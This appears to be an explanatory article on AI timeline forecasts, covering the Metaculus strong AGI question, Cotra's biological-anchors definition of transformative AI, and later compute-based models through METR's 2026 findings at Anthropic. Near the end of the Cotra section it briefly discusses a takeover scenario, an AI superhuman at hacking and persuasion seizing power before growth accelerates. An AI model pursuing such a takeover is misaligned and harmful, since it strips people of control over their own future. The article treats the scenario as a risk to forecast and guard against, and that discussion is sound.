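Suppose that by some year the exam and the programming test each have a 0.9 chance of being passed, the conversation test 0.8 and the car test 0.5. If the four results are independent, the chance of passing them all is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.32. If any system that could build the car could also pass the other three tests, the chance is 0.5, which is the maximum because passing all four includes building the car. Progress in AI tends to help with all four tests, so a realistic figure is somewhere between these two.

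Even if better language models made the exam, the programming and the conversation certain, the joint chance would rise only to 0.5. Removing the car from the list would raise it further, since the other three have a joint chance of 0.65 even if they are independent.

Forecasts from October 2025 fit this pattern. The strong question's median on Metaculus was then June 2033, four years later than the median for Barnett's Turing test, although Barnett's judges are harder to fool. Interpolating between the quartiles gives the strong question roughly a 30% chance of a date before 2030. If the tests are independent, dividing this by the 85% for Kurzweil's bet gives about a 35% chance of passing the other three tests together, and dividing it by the roughly 54% implied by Barnett's question gives about 55%. The exam and the programming test were already close to certain, so most of the remaining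 doubt must have been about the car, or about getting one system to do everything. This calculation is rough because the three questions had different forecasters.

Forecasters give a similar date for a simpler physical task. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* showed a median of 13 August 2030 at some point after April 2026, between the strong question's readings for late October and early December. Only 19 people had made a forecast. A computer has far fewer parts than the Ferrari, but the robots have to be on sale.

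If the car sets the date, it is odd that the strong question's median has moved so much. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the February 2026 median as 2033. By early December it was April 2030. The year's published assembly results don't justify moving the date about three years earlier. The median alone doesn't show why it moved. Some forecasters may expect AI to automate AI research first and then solve robotics quickly. Others may be predicting their own idea of AGI and largely ignoring the car, as one critic of the questions suspected.

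### Settling the question without a complete test

Nobody necessarily has to build the car. Metaculus lists three routes to resolution, and whichever comes first counts:

- a direct demonstration that one system meets all the criteria;
- a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them;
- a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses.

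A company whose robot had built several kits of similar difficulty could therefore state that the robot could also build the Ferrari and hold a two-hour conversation, and that might be enough. The statement would have to address these criteria, though, so Greg Brockman's claim of AGI, which Latent Space reported at Astra's launch, doesn't count because it left the term undefined. The *RoboBuilder* results would also make it hard to claim credibly that Astra could build the car.

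The committee needs only two votes, so the author and one expert could settle the question. They have to judge that a system meets the criteria, but the rules don't require them to see it meet them. The answer would then be the date the system and its capabilities were first described in public, which could be well before the vote.

These routes make the date depend less on whether somebody organises the tests. The 0.5 for the car in the example above should therefore be the chance that a system could build it, which is higher than the chance that anyone will have filmed one doing so. The routes also make the outcome harder to predict, because forecasters who agree about what robots will be able to do in 2029 can still disagree about what a company will say or how three people will vote.

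### Too strict and too weak

80,000 Hours argues that the strong question's definition is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do remote office work or help with scientific research long before it met the criteria. It is also too weak because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project or have an original scientific idea, so a model could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

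Other critics think the strong question is too weak. As with the weak question, a system might be trained just for the listed tests. People can bet on whether the criticism is right in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* After the Metaculus question resolves, the market's creator will decide whether it would be absurd to call the system that met its criteria AGI. A rough guide is whether anything fundamental, rather than a shortage of resources, would stop the system from running a company or developing new medicines. The market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though very few people had traded on it.

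As with the weak question, capable models failing the tests has so far been a bigger problem than a narrow system passing them too early. Models have proved major theorems, but none has passed every test, mainly because of the requirement to assemble a model car.

Dropping the Ferrari test would answer the first complaint but make the second one worse. A multiple-choice question takes about a minute and an interview problem perhaps an hour. Apart from the conversation, the Ferrari test is the only one on the list that requires hours of work in which an early mistake can spoil the result. Most jobs require work much closer to that than to anything in MMLU or APPS.

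## What does transformative AI mean in the biological anchors report?

Cotra defined TAI by its effect on the world economy rather than by tests such as passing an exam or assembling a model car, and she left open what kind of software it would be. The idea came from Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra worked. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) gives his definition as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but over a much shorter time. Cotra quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

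### A tenfold rise in growth

Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. She measures the impact by the growth of gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would raise the growth rate to between 20% and 30% a year. The Metaculus user nostramus quoted Cotra's definition at length in a question on the site.

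An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Period | Growth in GWP per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| After 1850 | 1% | 70 years |
| Today | 2% to 3% | 35 to 23 years |
| With TAI | 20% to 30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years |

An economy growing at 20% a year would become about six times larger in ten years, a change that takes roughly 90 years at 2%. A debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* makes the same comparison for output per person, and adds that 90 years was long enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships.

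Cotra also says that if TAI is developed in year *Y*, the world economy will more than double by year *Y* + 4. That leaves almost no time for a slow start, because four years of 20% growth would multiply the economy by only 2.07. If growth instead rose each year, from 5% to 10%, 15% and then 20%, the economy would be just 59% larger after four years. The Industrial Revolution took about 150 years to raise growth tenfold, so TAI would have to produce a similar acceleration far faster.

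### Used wherever it would be profitable

The biological anchors report defines transformative AI (TAI) as software that would raise economic growth tenfold *if* people used it everywhere it was profitable. Whether software counts as TAI therefore depends on what it could do, even if people don't use it that widely.

Suppose a company trains a model in 2035 that could do most jobs more cheaply than people, and governments keep it out of hospitals, courts and factories for ten years. GWP might keep growing at 3%, but the model would have been TAI since 2035. Measured growth could also lag years behind the arrival of TAI because businesses take time to reorganise their work, and there may not be enough chips to run all the copies they want. The doubling by *Y* + 4 applies to a world without these delays.

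People often leave the condition out. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, describes her TAI simply as AI that drives GWP to grow by about 20% to 30% a year. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Cotra similarly said that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Under these shorter definitions, the company's model would not be TAI until at least 2045. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give dates for "TAI" ten years apart.

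### Where the definition enters the calculation

Cotra's model has no variable for AI's effect on economic growth. GDP appears only in the cap on spending. The definition of TAI matters earlier, in the estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs.

Most of the weight is on the neural network anchors. In Part 3 of the report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), they share a formula:

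*training compute = F × H × K × P^α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person does in one second. *H* is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell how well it is doing. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. *K × P^α* is the number of training examples, each one horizon long.

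In Cotra's central estimates, a transformative model would perform 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With the values from one of her worked examples, *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, it would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples. If each example lasts a subjective year, training would take about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to her median of 10³⁸ for long horizons. Her medians for medium and short horizons are 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³¹, a slightly wider range than in Epoch AI's summary.

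The formula applies equally well to models that are not transformative. Cotra used it for a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, much as the weak AGI question's Atari test requires. She estimated that training one would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million in 2020. That amount of compute is less than a billionth of her median for a transformative model with a medium horizon, the case she considered most likely. To get a date for TAI from the formula, a forecaster has to decide how large a transformative model is and how long its training tasks last, and the definition of TAI affects both decisions.

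Cotra based her estimate of the model's size on a "virtual human", a program that could do whatever a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She told Filan that this would be enough to transform the economy but probably a little more than necessary, since a transformative model could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere. She therefore divided the size of the brain by ten. She then multiplied by about a hundred because engineers usually do worse than evolution. Cameras, for example, have fewer megapixels than eyes and take more energy to make. Together, these adjustments give a model about ten times the size of the brain.

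In the calculation, "transformative" differs most clearly from "as capable as a person" in the allowance for gaps. Making the model ten times smaller reduces both *F* and *P* tenfold, which under the formula cuts training compute by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

The growth figure matters more for the length of the tasks. Cotra considered what a model trained in 2020 would have to do for the world economy to double by about 2024. It might automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy would speed up almost immediately. Or it might speed up research by much more than tenfold, so that another technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, could arrive within a couple of years and raise growth.

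In either case, Cotra argued, the model would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as people do. The models of 2020 learned far less efficiently. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a better learning method by hand, so she thought they would probably have to train a model to become a good learner. Animals became good learners through evolution, but differences in how well they learned could affect selection only after they had lived long enough to reproduce. Cotra therefore took a horizon of months or years as the default, though she listed several ways researchers might shorten it.

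A less demanding definition of TAI would not have led Cotra to such long horizons. She thought models trained only on short tasks could probably automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of human labour, including customer service calls and routine office work. If TAI had meant automating 5% of labour, her short-horizon estimate might have been enough.

The exact growth rate in the definition hardly matters. Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions of TAI, and the uncertainty about horizons supports this. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a model must learn skills with horizons ranging from one second to 32 years. If a fifth of its training examples can go to the shortest skills, a fifth of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 4.4 years. If the share is four-fifths each time, the average is 15 minutes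 and training takes about 150,000 times less compute. Horizon estimates are therefore too uncertain to distinguish a model that would raise growth to 15% from one that would raise it to 20%.

Karnofsky's summary shows that the report's forecast is only loosely tied to its definition of transformative AI. *Forecasting transformative AI* focuses on AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which Karnofsky calls PASTA. He describes the calculation as an estimate of the cost of training a brain-sized model to do the hardest tasks people do. He doesn't recalculate anything for the new definition, and the chances he reports, about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100, are essentially Cotra's figures.

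Growth also affected the weight Cotra gave her lowest estimates. According to the lifetime anchor, a company could perhaps already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Cotra objected that companies would have done so if it were that cheap, and that economic growth would have had to jump from about 3% to 30% without passing through the rates in between. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and assigned less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

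Her argument about companies is persuasive only if the system would be worth an enormous amount of money. A machine that could pass the strong AGI question's exams, hold a two-hour conversation and assemble a model Ferrari might not have earned back a billion dollars in 2020. So if nobody had built one, that would have been much weaker evidence that training one was expensive.

### What happens in 2052

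Once the compute becomes affordable, someone still has to pay for the training run and finish it, and businesses have to adopt the model, before growth can reach 20%. Filan asked Cotra whether training might take decades. She thought it probably wouldn't for most of her anchors, because developers can process something like 100,000 examples at once, but training time might be a problem for the most expensive ones.

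The calculation also covers only one route to TAI, a single model with copies working throughout the economy. The definition, though, allows for any collection of programs. Cotra told Filan that TAI could therefore come earlier, since several specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone could afford to train one model that could do so alone.

In Part 4 of the report, Cotra warns that the model overstates the chance of TAI at first and understates it later. Karnofsky quotes this warning in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected AGI to come from methods Cotra hadn't modelled. Some of Cotra's technical advisers thought the model's probabilities were generally too low, but she decided to treat them as a "rough central estimate" of when TAI would be developed.

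Treating 2052 as a forecast of TAI therefore requires accepting Cotra's judgment that the errors in each direction roughly cancel out by mid-century. Karnofsky suspected that the errors didn't quite cancel out, and that the model's date was more likely to be too late than too early. Neither offered 2052 as the year when measured growth would reach 20%.

The date also depends heavily on inputs unrelated to the definition. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance of TAI by 2036 as 2% under Cotra's conservative assumptions, 18% under her best guess and 45% under her aggressive assumptions. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year and Cotra had assumed about 30%. She would have made the same mistake if she had defined TAI as 15% growth or as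 a machine that passes a Turing test.

### Why define AI by its impact?

Cotra told Filan that the definition was meant to capture what could be intensely good or bad about progress in AI, while staying neutral about everything else. People usually define AGI as a program that can do everything a person can do. That definition leads to arguments that don't affect how much the world changes, such as whether AGI must be a single program, or whether it counts if it has no feelings or cannot love.

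Defining TAI by its impact suited Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how to spend its money. Cotra said that the most important question for the organisation was whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for TAI within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would put more money into AI risk than into other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because it would have a good idea of which institutions and methods would be involved. For that decision, a collection of narrow programs that together doubled the economy in three years would matter far more than a system that passed every exam but changed nothing, even if none of the programs could hold a conversation.

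Filan pointed out that such a definition gives little idea of what the software looks like or does. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback and said that she and her colleagues had more concrete systems in mind when they thought about strategy. The single transformative model in her calculation is one of those systems.

### Criticisms of the definition

The growth figures in Cotra's definition rule out ordinary software, which might otherwise already qualify because "as profound as the Industrial Revolution" is so vague. One critic estimated that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, when computers became essential to it. But thirtyfold growth over 80 years is only about 4.3% a year, which is too slow to meet the definition. If growth did rise tenfold, software would probably be one of several causes, and Cotra doesn't specify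 how large its contribution must be.

A defender of the term "transformative AI" conceded that it was too vague to give to expert forecasters, but hadn't seen a better way to express the same idea. A critic asked why anybody should then try to forecast the year it will arrive. This is a fair objection to treating Cotra's date like a Metaculus forecast, because no administrator could establish what a model *would* do to growth if every business used it wherever profitable, at least until businesses had done so. Cotra could still do her calculation because she only needed a range for the computation required, but nobody may ever be able to say exactly how many years off her date was.

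*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a growth test that is easier to check, requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its previous maximum. This excludes recoveries. An economy that shrank by a quarter and then returned to its former size within a year would have grown by 33% that year. However, the test omits the profitable-use condition, so it would identify when AI affected the economy and could miss a model that nobody was allowed to use.

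A more fundamental objection is that GWP may measure the wrong thing. The economist Anton Korinek makes this argument in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, but it applies equally to Cotra's definition. GWP counts what people consume and what they invest in lasting equipment. A new server farm counts as investment, but most of the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses counts only as an input to something else. If AI systems pushed up the price of energy, the human economy could even shrink. In one of Korinek's central scenarios, AI takes off while measured GDP stays roughly flat.

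He compares this to two islands. The humans on one sell oil to the AIs on the other in exchange for amazing services. Human GDP grows modestly because these services are only a small part of what the humans consume and the humans' energy gets more expensive every year. The AIs' own version of GDP almost doubles every year.

Davidson published responses to several of Korinek's comments, but not to this one. One possible reply is that the analogy leaves everything the AIs produce out of the human accounts. If human companies owned the AI systems and kept doubling the number of servers, the investment alone would eventually make GWP grow very quickly. Korinek's scenario is more convincing for AIs that own property and trade on their own behalf than for AIs that work for a company. Cotra also allowed, in a footnote to her report, that AI could be transformative without GDP growing as her definition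 describes. Korinek's objection doesn't change Cotra's date, since GWP growth isn't part of the formula. It is a bigger problem for anyone waiting for growth statistics to confirm that TAI has arrived.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argues that AI might take over the world before GDP accelerates. The profitable-use condition addresses part of this worry, because software that could have raised growth tenfold would count as TAI even if it seized power first. But the condition doesn't help if taking over is easier than transforming the economy. A system that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion but poor at running factories could be extremely dangerous and still not meet Cotra's definition. In that case, even a perfect forecast of TAI would give Open Philanthropy a date too late for preventing the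 risk it was worried about.

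## Do later compute-based models still forecast economic transformation?

Most later compute-based models don't forecast economic transformation. The forecasters who adopted Cotra's method kept its central comparison, between the compute a system needs and the compute people can afford, but most of them changed what the system has to do. In 2022, Cotra changed her own target to AI that could automate AI research. In 2023, Tom Davidson forecast when AI would automate cognitive work, and Epoch AI estimated what it would take to match people at one long, valuable task. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will replace programmers, then AI researchers, then experts in general. Only Matthew Barnett, also in 2023, went back to forecasting economic growth.

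Dropping economic growth from the later models required few changes because Cotra's formula never included it. The formula used a capability as a proxy for growth, and the later models differ mainly in which capability they use.

### Cotra's lower bar

In 2020, Cotra pictured a transformative model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. The huge supply of artificial scientists would then set off explosive technological progress. She kept the term TAI, but by August 2022 she thought it was enough for AI to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, provided this made AI progress many times faster. She expected the faster research to soon produce AI that could automate science.

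In Cotra's simplified example, human researchers working alone are ten years away from building an AI scientist. If they acquire AI developers that make the field ten times faster, they are one year away. The lower bar is then met only a year before the higher one, so for her purposes it hardly matters which one she forecasts.

Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with the lower bar for TAI. The lower bar reduces the compute required because a model that automates one field can be smaller than one that automates them all, and because AI development seemed to her easier than most fields to learn from short training tasks.

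Her next reason also follows from the redefinition. She no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn so efficiently, though she had still seen little evidence that models could become efficient learners without the long, compute-intensive training tasks she had assumed in 2020. She also gave more weight to the possibility that a scaled-up GPT would be enough, partly because the new definition's lower bar made short training tasks more plausible.

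She also revised her forecast for reasons unrelated to definitions. AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters expected, which moved her date earlier. The date moved later because companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products, and because a DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla had shown that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

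Cotra didn't say how many of the ten years came from the lower bar, but her 2020 formula can be used for a rough estimate. A model a tenth of the size needs about 63 times less training compute, which at her growth rates becomes affordable four and a half years sooner. Making the training tasks a tenth as long brings that date forward another two and a half years. These tenfold reductions are illustrative, but they would explain seven of the ten years even if her view of how fast AI was advancing hadn't changed.

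One reader of the update doubted that the lower bar was transformative. The reader argued that much of the recent progress had come from simple techniques and enormous amounts of compute, so even if AI replaced every human researcher, the available compute would still limit the field's progress. If that is right, automating AI research would not quickly lead to automated science, and Cotra had begun forecasting an event that might come long before any economic transformation.

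### Davidson's percentage of cognitive work

Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single threshold with a scale in his 2023 compute-centric model. The model tracks the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. The two points of most interest are 20% and 100%, and he calls 100% AGI. AI counts as able to perform a task if businesses could profitably hand the task to it after at most a year of engineering and reorganisation.

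The weighting stops AI from scoring highly by mastering thousands of tasks that nobody pays for. The profit condition resembles Cotra's, but the event no longer involves growth. Davidson's AGI would have arrived if every business could automate its office work within a year, even if a law prevented all of them from doing so.

Davidson set the compute requirement for 100% automation in the same way as biological anchors, then estimated how much less effective compute would be enough for 20%, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Between those points, AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips. The extra research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and so lets AI automate more tasks. In Cotra's model, by contrast, algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

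Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with his own settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that sets its compute requirement the same way, gives 2034 with its median settings.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, forecasts when a model could match people at a transformative task, such as writing a scientific paper. It estimates the compute required from the errors that language models make, rather than from comparisons with the brain.

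A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Some of its errors are unavoidable, because nobody could predict exactly what a person will write. Call the avoidable error per token *D*. A perfect judge reading a text of unknown origin gathers evidence about its author at an average rate of *D* per token, so the number of tokens needed to reach odds of *O* to 1 is about

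*k = ln(O) / D*

A judge who starts undecided needs odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% sure. If *D* is 0.01, reaching those odds takes about 220 tokens, or a long paragraph. If *D* is 0.001, it takes 2,200 tokens, or a short article. If a model's writing passes for a scientist's over a whole paper, the model can, in effect, do what the scientist does when writing one.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of task. Under the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *D* is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power of 0.154. Making the convincing text ten times longer therefore requires about three million times as much compute. At the growth rates in Cotra's 2020 report, that increase would take 16 years. Two people who accept every step of the method could still disagree by more than a decade if one had in mind a two-page summary and the other a 20-page paper.

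The result is an upper bound on the requirement. Human judges are less perceptive than perfect ones, so a model can fool them with a larger *D*. A model may also do the work without passing for a person, since a proof can be valid even if no mathematician would write it that way. Epoch AI later built an interactive version that converts the upper bound into dates, which depend on the assumptions users enter.

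Of all the compute-based targets, this one is the most like a Metaculus test, because it also depends on whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. But the judge only reads, and doesn't ask the model trick questions or request images from it.

### Barnett returns to growth

Later in 2023, Barnett set out a broader framework for Epoch AI in which the forecast event is again economic. He expected AI to matter mainly by automating labour, and expected this to cause an explosion in productivity. He gave TAI a 40% chance of arriving before 2043.

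Barnett also argued that AI's effect on the economy depends on the total amount of work it takes over, not on how many systems share that work, so a single general system is the wrong thing to wait for. If separate systems took over accounting, driving, programming and drug discovery, output could soar before any one system could do all four. A forecaster watching for one system that can do everything would date the change by whichever ability AI gained last, as the strong AGI question does with its model car task.

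A forecast that uses this definition has to cover politics as well as technology. In the discussion of Cotra's 2022 update, one reader pointed out that governments had allowed cars and computers to spread with few rules but had tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, he argued, every forecast that assumed no slowdown would look bad in hindsight. Such regulation would delay growth even though AGI, as Davidson defines it, could still arrive on schedule.

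### Coder, researcher, expert

The AI Futures Project largely abandoned the term AGI, because people define it differently, and dates a series of milestones instead. The three that matter most describe what an AI system could do if somebody dropped it into the present-day world:

- An Automated Coder (AC) could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Using 5% of the company's compute, it would be as productive as the human programmers would be without AI.
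- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AC that can also replace the researchers. Using 1% of the compute, it would choose experiments and learn from them as well as if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or outdoes the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

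These standards are demanding, but TED-AI requires a system to do fewer jobs at once than it first appears. The system must be able to do any of those jobs, but it only has to do any 10% of them at the same time, using half of America's AI-relevant compute. A system that barely met this standard could do about a fifth of the jobs if it had all of that compute, so the first TED-AI might leave most office workers in their jobs until companies had built more data centres.

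The wording of TED-AI also covers a range of difficulty. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The second could come noticeably later, because many remote jobs don't require a top expert, and a system could replace nearly everyone in them without being as good as the best radiologist or tax lawyer.

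Effective compute links the three milestones. The model first estimates how much effective compute an AC needs and when a company will have it. The AC then speeds up coding, so the company can run experiments faster, though its supply of chips is still limited. Meanwhile, AI improves at research taste, the ability to pick good experiments and interpret the results. SAR arrives when AI reaches the level of the best human. One input is how much more the best researcher gets out of an experiment than the median researcher. Lifland put this at 3.7 times until August 2026, when he raised it to four.

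TED-AI has the weakest link to compute. The model mainly covers software research, and the AI Futures Project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. The model does not include growth in the wider economy.

### How the forecasts for AC moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated the requirement for AC using coding tasks that METR had timed skilled people doing. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters extrapolated the growth of this horizon and guessed how long it would need to be for an AC.

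This model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The event was the same and the evidence nearly the same, so the five-year difference came from improvements to the model. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Including the compute needed for experiments, slower growth in compute and staff, and changes to other parameters each added about a year.

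Thomas Kwa thought that the new model was still too sensitive to the time horizon. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he pointed out that one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether longer horizons get easier to reach, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and no time horizon. It tracks *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can automate:

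*ln[f / (1 − f)] = v × ln(E / E_half)*

*E* is effective compute, and *E_half* is the amount at which AI can automate half the work. The parameter *v* is how quickly extra compute increases automation. Kwa's median date for *f* passing 99% is in 2032.

Kwa's forecast date depends on his choice of 99% automation as the threshold. In his formula, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 27 and 10,000 to go from automating half the work to automating 90% of it, depending on where *v* falls in his range. To go from half to 99%, it has to grow by a factor of between 1,000 and 240 million. At his assumed starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, the step from 90% to 99% takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Automation would shorten that time, but a forecaster who thinks 90% is transformative enough can accept all of Kwa's numbers and still expect an earlier date.

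The AI Futures Project revised its AC forecasts twice before November 2026. The medians below are from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the successor to that report, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast | Basis for the AC requirement | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizon | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Time horizon, with newer data | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
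| August 2026 | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April both forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this lower requirement alone brings AC forward by just over six months. Kokotajlo had changed his view of which test score corresponds to AC while keeping the same definition of AC.

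That was the weakness the August version tried to fix. Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company dismiss its programmers, or whether any finite one would. The AI Futures Project therefore added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, as a second basis for the estimate. Kokotajlo had wanted to use it in December but had no good data. A simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate. If *d* is the doubling time, the time left until AC is

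*t = d × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]*

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts AC in May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speed-up in April, while a METR study had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR suspected that programmers who found AI useful had been less willing to take part. With a current uplift of 1.1 and the same doubling time, AC would arrive in the autumn of 2029.

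The third basis was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. This brought money back into the calculation, but only as a sign of what AI could do. The forecasters guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC, then used the trend to convert that revenue into a level of capability.

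All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The methods were less independent than they look, because the same person chose the inputs to each. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

In August the authors also began making every forecast conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they had been unclear about whether they were predicting what would happen or what could happen, and some of them had assumed that governments would not intervene. The change made the forecasts easier to interpret but less comparable with Metaculus dates.

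### What METR found at Anthropic

Three months later, all the authors expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI much, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change.

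Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal performance data, including data on unreleased models, along with compute and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

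Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from these two estimates. One way to approximate it is to treat the acceleration as multiplicative and assign AI 80% of the exponent, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. In August they had judged that the real world was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario. By METR's numbers, AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

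They then estimated a date for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
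| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date gets later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly at that time than in most of the runs that reach 1.7. Some of the other methods are conservative because they ignore the help AI will give to further progress. Agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and some on its employees' reports of their own productivity.

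The METR estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for the same share of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is 1.3, not 1.7. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, while a SAR has to decide which questions are worth asking. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

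Still, the report is the best evidence so far on the objection to Cotra's lower bar. If compute were the only constraint on AI research, AI assistance could not have sped it up much, but METR found a substantial speedup and no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This makes it more plausible that automating AI research would quickly lead to much better AI, though it doesn't show how quickly the economy would respond.

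Cotra, who by then had colleagues at METR but had not worked on the investigation, also drew strong conclusions from it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which applies when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She was now applying a test based on the pace of progress inside one company, whereas in 2020 she had defined the important event by economic growth.

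### A capability test, but not Metaculus's

The table compares the targets on five properties, with the strong AGI question in the last row.

| Target | One system or many? | Physical tasks? | Limit on cost? | Must people deploy it? | Must growth rise? |
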